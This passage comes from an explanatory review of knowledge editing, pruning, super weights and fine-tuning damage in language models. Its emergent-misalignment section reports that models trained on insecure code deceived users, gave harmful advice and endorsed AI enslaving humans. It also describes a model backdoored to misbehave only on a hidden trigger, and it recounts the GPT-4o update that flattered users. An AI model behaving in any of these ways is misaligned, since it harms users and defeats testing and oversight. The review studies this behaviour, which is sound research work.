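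To find out why, they added random noise to the new value until the model stopped giving the right answer. A value for one fact tolerated noise of size 92.9 on average, while a value for several facts tolerated only 23.3. Rewording the prompt shifted the layer's output by about 26.1, which is enough to break a value for several facts. The keys for different wordings were very similar (cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.92, where 1 means the same direction), but the correction by C magnified the small differences, as in the last row of the two-weight table. Leaving out the correction reduced the shift to 17.4.

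Liu and colleagues argue that the correction is unnecessary because the keys of different subjects hardly overlap (their average similarity is about 0.04). That average is good evidence about two subjects picked at random, but weaker evidence about related subjects, such as two French cities or two physicists. Their keys probably overlap more, and spillover is most likely between them.

The same overlap between facts may cause both the wanted and the unwanted changes. *ChainEdit* (2025) cites one study that found that facts with similar internal vectors are more prone to harmful side effects, and another that used the similarity of gradients to analyse the beneficial ones. An edit spreads to whatever the network represents similarly, but the consequences of a fact depend on logic. If an edit moves Paris to another country, Marseille should stay where it is, even though the two cities are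 similar. An edit that gives the United Kingdom a new prime minister should also change the answer to who the prime minister's spouse is, although the spouse has little in common with the country.

### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

ROME and MEMIT use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. The rationale is that a fact should be easiest to replace where the network stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. The traces often pointed to layers outside those that MEMIT edits, such as layers 16 to 20. The researchers edited each fact at several layers and measured the increase in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If tracing were a good guide, an edit should have worked better at layers where the fact's trace was stronger.

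The tracing result for a fact did not predict how well an edit to that fact would succeed. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages should be interpreted cautiously because ROME worked at almost every layer. Its average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Most of the variation explained by the choice of layer is therefore probably the difference between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also found no relationship between tracing results and editing success with other editing methods, measures of success,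 models and datasets. They did find one when they designed a version of the editing task to match the tracing procedure as closely as possible, but even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

One explanation is that all the layers add to the same running result. A strong enough signal for "Paris" in layer 6 can outweigh a memory of Seattle that the network retrieves in layer 16, so an edit can succeed without changing the stored fact. An edit's success doesn't confirm the theory behind it, although many researchers have used it as confirmation.

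Hase and colleagues conclude that understanding better how a model works may not always show how best to change it. Their experiments support this for tracing, which identifies the vectors that carry a piece of information but not what else the weights that produce those vectors do. A method that revealed those other functions might be much more useful, at least for predicting side effects.

### What should a correct edit change?

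Scoring ripple effects or locality requires knowing which answers should change. Cohen and colleagues wrote rules by hand for 54 relations, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect. The difficulty is partly conceptual, because an edit request often doesn't determine the right answer.

A request to replace Johnson with Sunak as prime minister could mean that the world has changed or that the model was wrong. In the first case, Johnson was still prime minister in 2020, but in the second he may never have been. The editor receives the same instruction either way, because it contains only a subject, a relation and an object, with no date.

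Edits that insert invented facts are harder to interpret. CounterFact includes edits such as moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome. If the Louvre is in Rome, it can't be true both that the Louvre stands by the Seine and that the Seine does not flow through Rome. To stay consistent, the model has to drop one of these claims, but logic doesn't determine which. A person would want to know whether the museum had moved, which the edit doesn't specify. Other consequences are likely but not certain, such as a footballer moving house after joining a foreign club.

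Some failures on these benchmarks may be reasonable. In one MQuAKE item, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The question is where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters, and the expected answer is Beijing, because Watt worked at the university. But Watt died in 1819 and the film came out in 2008, so a careful reader would assume that the creator was another James Watt and would not answer Beijing.

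This ambiguity can't explain the poor results in general. The real changes in MQuAKE concern offices that passed from one person to another, so the expected answers are clear, yet ROME and MEMIT did even worse on these changes than on the invented edits. The ambiguity does make small differences between methods on invented edits hard to interpret, since a higher score may only mean closer agreement with the benchmark's rules.

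### Training the consequences along with the fact

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, do not try to make a minimal edit. They teach the model to use the new fact. For a new chief executive of McDonald's named Robert Sterling, the procedure is as follows:

1. Another language model writes a short background story about the appointment.
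2. The model that is to learn the fact lists related things it already knows, such as the company's slogan, and writes questions that combine them with the news, such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?"
3. A copy of the model that can see the story answers the questions.
4. A second copy, which usually can't see the story, learns to match the first copy's output probabilities. Only a small set of added weights changes.

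The story also includes some details that a bare edit request leaves out, such as the circumstances of the change. The table shows Qwen3-32B's percentage of correct answers on a set of realistic updates, many of them about fictional people, when the model answers without written reasoning.

| Method | Rephrased question about the new fact | Neighbouring facts | Multi-step questions | Multi-step questions with two or three new facts |
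|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7 | 76.3 | 3.0 | 13.5 |
| MEMIT | 61.7 | 80.7 | 3.6 | 15.6 |
| SFT on direct questions | 100 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 36.5 |
| Two copies, direct questions | 98.2 | 91.7 | 88.7 | 62.5 |
| Two copies, multi-step questions | 99.4 | 90.4 | 93.8 | 71.9 |

Multi-step training gave the best results on multi-step questions, but ordinary SFT achieved most of the same improvement over ROME. SFT also preserved neighbouring facts better than ROME or MEMIT did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ROME, because the experimenters inserted all the facts as a batch and ROME is meant for one at a time. This objection does not apply to MEMIT, which is designed for batches.

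SFT did less well on the invented edits from MQuAKE, which contradict what the model already knows. It kept 52.7% of neighbouring facts, against 69.9% for ROME, 75.4% for MEMIT and 83.3% for the multi-step training. Gao and colleagues report that their method improved multi-step answers on these edits by 90% on average over the best alternative. The method that did best overall on both sets specified the desired behaviour in detail and used gradient descent to find the weights.

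## What happens after thousands of edits?

Keeping a model up to date by editing would require continual edits, each to weights that earlier edits had already changed. Researchers call this sequential editing. The small disturbances that each edit causes elsewhere can add up until the model stops working. In 2024, most methods could make only a few dozen edits before the model declined. Some methods now keep a model working through 20,000 edits, but the model often makes poor use of the new facts.

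### Slow decline and sudden collapse

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, applied four editing methods to three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on eight ordinary tasks, such as arithmetic, summarising and dialogue. Scores fluctuated and tended to fall as edits accumulated. A single edit with KN, a method that rewrites the neurons it links to a fact, brought LLaMA 7B's scores close to zero on all eight tasks.

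*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* follows the decline through sequences of 1,000 CounterFact edits, each about a different subject. At first nearly every ROME edit worked, but the model slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at four language tasks. Then, between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit destroyed almost everything, including the model's ability to take further edits. MEMIT lasted about 1,400 edits and forgot roughly a third as many earlier edits as ROME.

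With ROME, the edit that broke the model also broke an untouched model when the experimenters made it first. These "disabling edits" moved the weights about 400 times as far as ordinary ones. ROME's breaking point therefore probably depends more on when a disabling edit comes up than on how much damage has accumulated. With MEMIT, the edit that broke the model at the end of a sequence did not break it when made first, so accumulated damage is the more likely cause.

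In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used perplexity to search for edits that disable a model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log probability a model gives each token of ordinary text, so a high value means the model predicts such text badly. In all three models they tested, they found single ROME edits that caused collapse. GPT-J, for example, produced meaningless text after an edit stating that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter.

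The usual check for side effects, the locality test, can miss such a collapse. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the manufacturer of Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft. The edited model passed the locality test perfectly, but its perplexity was 6,275 and it scored 54.6% on a two-choice test of physical common sense, where guessing gives 50%. Another edit changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto. That model failed the locality test completely, but its perplexity was only 68 and it scored 70.8% on the common sense test.

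*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that most methods preserved Llama 2 7B's abilities for fewer than 20 edits, though a few preserved them for hundreds. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or the related method PMET, models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. Larger models declined more slowly under ROME, but size made no clear difference under MEMIT. The paper also concludes that editing weakens safety, although many methods improved the safety scores after 100 edits.

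### Why the model breaks down

Gu and colleagues attribute the loss of abilities to overfitting, meaning that the weights fit the edited facts too closely at the expense of everything else. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 20% of the entries in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7% of their original value, and after 15 edits, 73% had. The total change was seven times as large after 15 edits as after one. It would have been about four times as large if the edits had been unrelated and equal in size, and fifteen times as large if they had been identical, so the edits may have partly reinforced one another. The weights moved a long way, but this doesn't show that overfitting caused the loss of abilities.

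To limit how far edits move the weights, Gu and colleagues proposed RECT, which keeps the 40% of each update's entries that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. The models kept more of their general abilities and over 94% of the editing performance. The researchers left open whether this would still work with more edits.

In longer sequences of edits, the weights can grow enormously. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, tracked the norm, or overall size, of one matrix in GPT-J during MEMIT edits. It rose from 106 to 5,590 after 2,000 edits and to 20,947 after 10,000. A matrix this large could make its layer's output so big that the other layers have little effect.

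Zhang and colleagues argue that the direction of the change also matters. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of separate channels:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each channel measures how much of the input lies along one direction, v, multiplies that amount by a strength, σ, and outputs the result along another direction, u. The directions u and v are called the matrix's singular directions, and those with the greatest strengths are called dominant.

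In Llama 3 8B, Zhang and colleagues kept only the strongest channels, which together made up 5% of the total strength, and the model retained 62.6% of its original performance on four language tasks. Guessing could account for much of that score, because the tasks have two possible answers. They also added random changes of equal total size to different groups of directions. Changes to the dominant directions did severe harm, while changes to the weakest did almost none. However, the dominant groups contained fewer directions, so the same total change was more concentrated there.

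They then made 2,000 MEMIT edits, by the end of which the dominant directions were almost at right angles to their original ones. But performance began to fall rapidly after about 1,000 edits, while the dominant part of the matrix as a whole stayed similar to the original until about 1,500, when the similarity dropped sharply. The timing therefore doesn't establish which change caused the other. A better test is to protect these directions during editing and see whether the model still performs well.

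### Steering updates away from existing knowledge

AlphaEdit, introduced in 2024, confines each update to the null space of a set of preserved keys, meaning the input directions in which none of those keys has any component. This extends the harmless direction from the two-weight example to a large matrix. If the columns of K₀ are the preserved keys and P is the projection onto their null space, then PK₀ = 0. For any proposed update Δ,

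(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

so the outputs for the preserved keys stay exactly the same. AlphaEdit also takes the keys of earlier edits into account, which makes later updates less likely to overwrite them.

The guarantee does not cover facts outside the sample of keys, and a sufficiently varied sample leaves no direction completely unused. The method then has to make its edits in directions that the keys use very little, where each edit can still do slight damage. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3 collapsed after 3,000 edits with MEMIT or RECT and after 8,000 with AlphaEdit.

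Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, REVIVE, protects the dominant singular directions and needs no sample of text. It works as an addition to other editing methods:

1. Split the original matrix into its channels and mark the k strongest as protected.
2. Express the proposed update ΔW in the same directions, using the coefficients αᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ ΔW vⱼ.
3. Set αᵢⱼ to zero wherever either the input or the output direction is protected, and apply what remains.

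After 10,000 edits, Llama 3 models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their original performance on language tasks. REVIVE raised MEMIT's success rate on zsRE, a set of question-and-answer edits, from 0.08% to 83%. The GPT-J matrix grew only from 106 to 163. These results are good evidence that protecting the dominant directions helps, though REVIVE also makes the updates smaller, which may account for some of the benefit. Edits still affected similar subjects, whose score on CounterFact was 62% with MEMIT and REVIVE, compared with 90% before any editing.

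*HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) limits how many layers each edit changes. It trains one network to choose about half of the candidate layers for each fact, and another to turn the gradients for those layers into an update. Reinforcement learning rewards the first network when updating only the chosen layers works better than updating all the layers. After 20,000 zsRE edits, Llama 3's average score on six general tasks was still comparable to the original model's.

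In a shorter test, choosing the layers at random worked almost as well as HiEdit for inserting facts (80% success against 82%) but preserved fewer other answers (34% against 48%). This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that ROME can insert a fact at almost any layer. The choice of layers seems to matter more for preserving other answers than for inserting the fact.

The number of edits alone is a poor basis for comparing these methods, because inserting facts in groups is known to make a large difference. On zsRE with Llama 3, AlphaEdit scored 91% after 10,000 edits in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but 16% after 8,000 in Wang and colleagues'. Zhang's team inserted 100 facts at a time and changed the weights 100 times, while Wang's team inserted facts one at a time and changed the weights 8,000 times. Other settings may also have differed.

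### Why one batch does better than a sequence

When all the new facts are available at once, MEMIT can calculate a single compromise between them and the old knowledge. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) compares this with making the same edits one at a time. It works out how much the weights can grow after t edits if the keys and the changes each fact requires stay within fixed limits.

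If a method doesn't account for earlier edits, every update can be as large as the first, so the maximum growth after t edits is proportional to t. If it also protects the keys of earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does, the limit on each update shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t. The total can then grow only as fast as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/t, which is at most 1 + log t. Making all the edits in a single batch effectively averages the requests, so the limit doesn't grow with t. After 10,000 edits, protecting earlier keys allows about ten times as much growth as a single batch does. These are worst cases, and the assumptions fail near collapse, when the required changes become very large.

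Liu and colleagues then derived a sequential update that gives the same result as a batch. Rearranged, it is

W_new = W + λ [r + (W₀ − W)k] kᵀ A⁻¹

Here W₀ is the original matrix, W is the current one, and k is the new fact's key. The vector r is the change the fact would have required in the original model, λ is the weight given to new facts, and A is a running total of how strongly old and new keys point in each direction. The term (W₀ − W)k cancels the effect of earlier edits on the output for the new key, so the new edit doesn't build on their errors. The engineer needs to keep the original weights and A, but not every earlier fact. The equivalence is exact for a single layer, but may fail when a change in one layer alters the keys in the next.

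With this method, Qwen3-8B did not collapse after 10,000 separate CounterFact edits. Between the 1,000th and the 10,000th, its score on a general knowledge exam fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%, and the norms of the edited matrices grew by at most about a quarter. After all 10,000 edits, it still gave the new answer to 91.3% of the original prompts, but to only 49.0% of rephrased prompts, and its locality score was 8.8%. These last two scores were already only 54.4% and 11.3% after the first 1,000 edits, so the method prevented collapse but did not make the edits general or local.

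### How much of the success comes from lenient tests?

CounterFact's usual scoring is equally lenient for edited facts and similar subjects, because it only compares the probabilities of the old and new answers. A ruined model that assigns probabilities roughly at random would pass about half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-J scored 54% on this test after 10,000 unprotected MEMIT edits, but 0.1% on zsRE.

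Wang and colleagues therefore rescored several methods on CounterFact with a stricter test, which checks whether each token of the correct answer is the model's most probable choice. The table shows their results, in per cent, for Llama 3 8B after 8,000 edits made one at a time. HiEdit builds on RLEdit.

| Method | New answer, usual test | New answer, strict test | Rephrased, strict test | Unrelated facts, strict test |
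|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 21.7 |
| ROME | 59.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 73.1 | 11.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| RLEdit | 66.4 | 27.9 | 20.6 | 10.8 |
| HiEdit | 66.5 | 31.7 | 22.4 | 10.8 |

AlphaEdit and HiEdit swap places on the strict test. Even with HiEdit, the model gives the new answer less than a third of the time, and its score on unrelated facts is half what it was before editing. These figures also show that a low score on a strict test, such as Liu and colleagues' locality score of 8.8%, need not be entirely due to editing.

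zsRE can be lenient in another way. *Model Editing at Scale* reports that about 70% of successful zsRE edits failed when the experimenters turned the question into a sentence to complete. For example, GPT-2 XL learned to answer "1904" when asked for Martha Neumark's date of birth, but completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869. The edit had attached an answer to a form of question without making the fact available elsewhere.

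Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have recently questioned the standard tests, and that they did not try REVIVE on the newer ones. There is therefore much stronger evidence that models can keep working after thousands of edits than that they can use the edited facts.

### Storing facts in a separate memory

Some recent models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, have a memory that is separate from their main layers. When certain short sequences of tokens (n-grams) appear in the text, the model looks up the vector stored for each one and adds it to its calculation. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changes only these stored vectors.

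For each new fact, the model writes several versions of the prompt. EngramEdit then finds a change to the memory's output that makes the model give the new answer to all of them. It calculates the changes to the stored vectors for a whole batch of facts at once, because different facts may share an n-gram. It penalises changes to short or common n-grams more heavily, since these also occur in many unrelated texts.

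Cai and colleagues tested EngramEdit on LongCat-Flash-Lite, another model with such a memory. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, the new answer was rated more likely than the old one on 99.5% of the original prompts and 97.0% of the rephrased ones, and the score for unrelated facts was 85.2%, against 86.8% before editing. The best competing method that edits the main layers scored 99.1%, 67.1% and 63.5% on the same measures. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks, though it got noticeably worse at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The CounterFact scores do not come from the stricter test, but EngramEdit also had the highest success rates on zsRE.

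On MQuAKE's multi-step questions, EngramEdit did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning when the model answered directly, but nearly three times as well as the best alternative when the model wrote out its reasoning. Writing down an intermediate name can trigger the n-gram that holds the new fact, but a fact stored this way is available only when the right words appear. About 2% of the rephrased prompts triggered none of the vectors changed for their fact, and these accounted for half of the failures on rephrased prompts.

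## How can a tiny or narrow change have wide effects?

A network depends far more on some weights than on others. That is why a single ROME edit can destroy a language model, and why engineers can delete half of a model's weights and keep most of its abilities. Training on a narrow subject can also have wide effects, apparently because it can strengthen a tendency that shapes the model's answers on other subjects.

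### Deleting half the weights

Engineers prune a network by setting some of its weights to zero, usually to make it smaller or faster. Removing the weights closest to zero works badly in large language models because the inputs that the weights multiply vary so much in size. If a neuron adds up 0.1 × 100 and 1 × 1, deleting the smaller weight lowers the sum by 10, while deleting the larger one lowers it by only 1.

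Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore scored each weight by

score = |weight| × overall size of its input

The Wanda method measures the inputs on 128 passages of text, then deletes the lowest-scoring half of the weights behind each output and leaves the rest unchanged. The table shows average accuracy on seven tests and perplexity (lower is better) on Wikipedia text.

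| Model | Measure | Original | Half deleted by size alone | Half deleted by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Accuracy (%) | 60.0 | 46.9 | 54.2 |
| LLaMA 7B | Perplexity | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.26 |
| Llama 2 70B | Accuracy (%) | 67.1 | 60.9 | 67.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | Perplexity | 3.12 | 4.98 | 3.98 |

With Wanda, the larger model kept its accuracy, but its perplexity rose by 28%, as did the smaller model's. So the larger model got worse at predicting text, though the seven tests didn't show it.

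The tolerance also has a limit. When Sun and colleagues used their Wanda method to delete 70% of the weights of LLaMA 7B, its perplexity rose to 84.5. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends deleting less than 40% of a model that has to answer questions, but 60% to 70% of one used mainly for reasoning. The higher range looks optimistic given the Wanda result, although the paper also covers other methods, such as removing whole layers.

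### A single indispensable weight

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight of Llama 7B to zero, and the model began to produce gibberish. They call this weight a "super weight".

| Change to Llama 7B | Average accuracy on seven tests (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1 | 1,211 |
| The 7,000 other largest weights set to zero | 69.2 | 6.08 |
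| Super weight set to zero, its activation restored | 50.1 | 721 |

The paper describes accuracy without the super weight as no better than guessing, though some multiple-choice scores stayed well above chance. On a test of predicting a passage's last word, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

The super weight belongs to the second matrix of the feed-forward step in an early layer, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits. Each output of this matrix is a sum of many inputs multiplied by weights. In this case one input is already unusually large, and the super weight amplifies it so much that the product outweighs the rest of the sum:

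output ≈ large input × super weight

Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so this huge number, the "super activation", stays the same size through all the later layers. It also appears at the same position whatever the prompt. Earlier research, which Yu and colleagues cite, explained such activations as bias terms, constants that the network adds to its calculations. The later layers have learned to work with this constant, and zeroing the super weight reduces the constant by 75%.

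Without the super weight, the model gives too much probability to common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the altered model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

To see how much of the damage came from the missing activation, Yu and colleagues restored it by hand. They report that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also act in other ways. The true figure may be lower, because two of the seven scores in this condition match the original model's to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error. The recovery on the other five tests is about 31%.

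A few weights can matter so much because a weight's effect on the output depends on the size of its input. In a single matrix, changing a weight by δ when its input is x changes the output by δx, which is a squared error of δ²x². If the input is 100 times the usual size, the same change to the weight causes 10,000 times the squared error. Wanda can safely delete half the network's weights because its score takes the inputs into account. A super weight would score very high, so Wanda would keep it.

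### How common are super weights?

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on ten models. In five of them, they zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified, and all five models collapsed. OLMo-1B's perplexity rose from 13 to 47,951, and its accuracy on science questions fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, where guessing gives 25%. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose as sharply, but its accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The test checks which of four answers the model assigns the highest probability, and a model can sometimes still favor the correct one when it can no longer write.

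Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in the other five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and found no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. But they chose these weights by size, whereas Yu and colleagues look for sudden jumps in the activations. Yu and colleagues had already shown that thousands of very large weights are dispensable, so the five models may have super weights that Subramanian and colleagues missed.

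In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) did use activations to search for super weights. He tested four mixture-of-experts models. This design, which many leading models use, contains many parallel feed-forward networks ("experts") but uses only a few of them for each token. All four models had candidate super weights, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherently when he set them to zero. Wesel suggests that training usually spreads the work across experts, so no single weight becomes indispensable. He didn't test this explanation, and his sample is small.

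Changing important weights without deleting them can also ruin a model. Subramanian and colleagues chose 100 of OLMo-1B's 1.28 billion weights for their importance and trained only those on science questions. Accuracy on such questions fell from 60.7% to 25.3%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix instead raised accuracy to 64.2%, though they ran this control only once. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how they chose the important weights, and most of the 100 can't be super weights in Yu and colleagues' original sense, since that team found at most six in any model.

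### Training on insecure code

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. This "misalignment" includes deceiving users, giving them harmful advice and expressing hostility to people. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) extends the experiments and reviews other groups' work.

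Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. The researchers then asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another copy of GPT-4o to rate the harm in each answer and filter out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. Some answers said that AIs should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology.

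Three control experiments narrowed down the cause:

- Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned.
- Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security.
- Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests complied with such requests but did not show the same broad misalignment. The models trained on insecure code typically still refused them.

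The second control used the same code as the main experiment, so bad code alone doesn't produce the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the answers seem to express. Secretly adding a flaw to someone's program looks malicious, unlike supplying one on request.

The model's disposition changed, but it appears to have kept most of its skills. It could still answer the questions coherently. However, the article gives no scores on general tests of knowledge or reasoning, and filtering out incoherent answers would hide some kinds of damage.

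The effect is almost absent in weaker models and reaches about 50% in GPT-4.1. Another group found that it grows with model size in the Qwen and Llama families, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, but not in Gemma. By contrast, larger models probably lose a smaller share of their knowledge through forgetting.

Ordinary tests can miss this misalignment. The models gave more misaligned answers when asked to answer in the form of code, which resembles the training data. The researchers could also train a model to misbehave only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would see only normal behavior.

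Other kinds of training data have the same effect. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue lists of numbers, and then trained GPT-4o on the lists without those instructions. The lists often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and the trained model gave misaligned answers, mostly to questions in a format similar to the training data. Lists from a model without such instructions had almost no effect. In other laboratories, training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations about extreme sports produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. Most of these datasets are at least partly synthetic, so it is less clear how often the data companies actually use would cause misalignment.

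### Why the misbehaviour spreads

The leading explanation is that the network uses the same internal features for many kinds of harmful behaviour. Gradient descent can make insecure code more probable by strengthening one of these shared features, which then also affects answers about medicine or politics. One group that Betley and colleagues cite found that this kind of training strengthens a feature that the group calls a "toxic persona". Others reduced the misalignment by suppressing a direction in the network's vectors. A rank-one change to the weights, the form of update that ROME uses, is enough to cause the misalignment.

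*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. Betley and colleagues tested a version of this idea by fine-tuning a base model, which has had no safety training, on insecure code. The fine-tuned model answered every question with code, so they put their questions inside a program for a web application. It gave misaligned answers, so erosion of safety training can't be the whole cause. But it gave more of them than the version with further training, and another study found stronger effects in models without safety training. Safety training therefore seems to offer some protection, which fine-tuning may well weaken.

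The change in disposition can be easy to reverse. One study found that further training on a small number of harmless examples notably reduced the misalignment, even when the examples came from a different field. It also found that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure to cause the misalignment.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

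The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of users and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

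A modest change in how much each reward counts can reverse the direction of training. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If ratings count a tenth as much as the main reward, the honest answer wins by 0.85 to 0.79. If they count half as much, the flattering answer wins by 1.15 to 1.05, and RL makes flattery more probable. (These numbers are only an illustration, as OpenAI did not publish its own.)

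The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In a small user trial, people seemed to like it. But the new reward had trained the model partly to win users' approval, so the trial was a poor check on flattery. The safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good trial results.

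OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will test for sycophancy before release and block a launch over behaviour problems even if other metrics look good.

In a more harmless case, a habit spread from one setting to others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures while training an optional "Nerdy" personality. Its models began to mention goblins often, even outside that personality, but no single mention was enough to raise an alarm. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the company traced the habit to one reward signal by comparing answers with and without creature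 words.

### How often do small changes matter?

OpenAI concluded from the sycophancy episode that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". This is sound advice about testing, because neither the number of weights that change nor the narrowness of the training data limits the possible effects. Most small changes do little, though. Zeroing 7,000 of Llama 7B's largest weights lowered its accuracy by less than a point, and training on secure code didn't make models misaligned.

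If a network tolerates pruning, that is only weak evidence that a deliberate change to its behavior will be safe. The pruning method Wanda removes the weights that matter least to the output, while fine-tuning and knowledge editing have to change the output to succeed.

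## How far can the damage be prevented?

Fine-tuning has to change some of a model's outputs, so preventing damage means keeping the others steady while still letting the model learn the new skill. Researchers have tried protecting the old weights, penalising changes in the old outputs, training on old material again, storing new knowledge in separate parts of the network, and averaging the old and new weights afterwards. In recent experiments, some of these methods removed most of the measured damage. They usually require extra computation or weaken the new skill, and they have been tested mostly on smaller models and on abilities similar to the ones being protected.

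### Holding the weights in place

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) lets training change the weights that mattered little for an earlier task and restrains the rest. If the network finished learning task A with weights θ_A, training on task B minimises

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) × sum over all weights i of F_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)²

Here L_B is the error on the new task, λ sets the strength of the protection, and F_i is the importance of weight i. Kirkpatrick and others introduced the method in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) and compared the penalty to a spring that anchors the weights to their old values.

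The importance values come from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's probabilities are to each weight. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives the formula as

F_i = average over examples (x, y) of [∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θ_i]²

The penalty therefore estimates the damage, ½ (Δ · H_A Δ), with the Fisher information in place of the curvature H_A. The estimate needs examples of the old task, though not always many. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 samples were enough for networks that classified small images.

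The full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. EWC keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight. This is enough in the two-weight network from earlier, which had learned to output 1 on the input (1, 0). Only its first weight is important, so EWC holds that weight and changes the other, giving the harmless update (1, −0.75).

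Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) can fail even when some set of weights would give the right output on both the old and new inputs. Suppose a linear network has weights (0.6, 0.8) and correctly outputs 1 on the old input (0.6, 0.8), and must now output 0 on (1, 0). The weights (0, 1.25) would satisfy both requirements. But EWC penalizes changes to each weight separately, and the output on the new input doesn't depend on the second weight, so training lowers only the first. When the new output reaches 0, the old one has fallen to 0.64. The full Fisher matrix would have shown that raising the second weight can offset lowering the first. Null-space projection, which AlphaEdit uses for knowledge editing, accounts for such combinations.

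EWC also becomes harder to justify as tasks accumulate. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) points out that the original paper derived the penalty only for two tasks, and that a later critic questioned its use for more than two.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is much more common with language models. It freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

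W_new = W + BA

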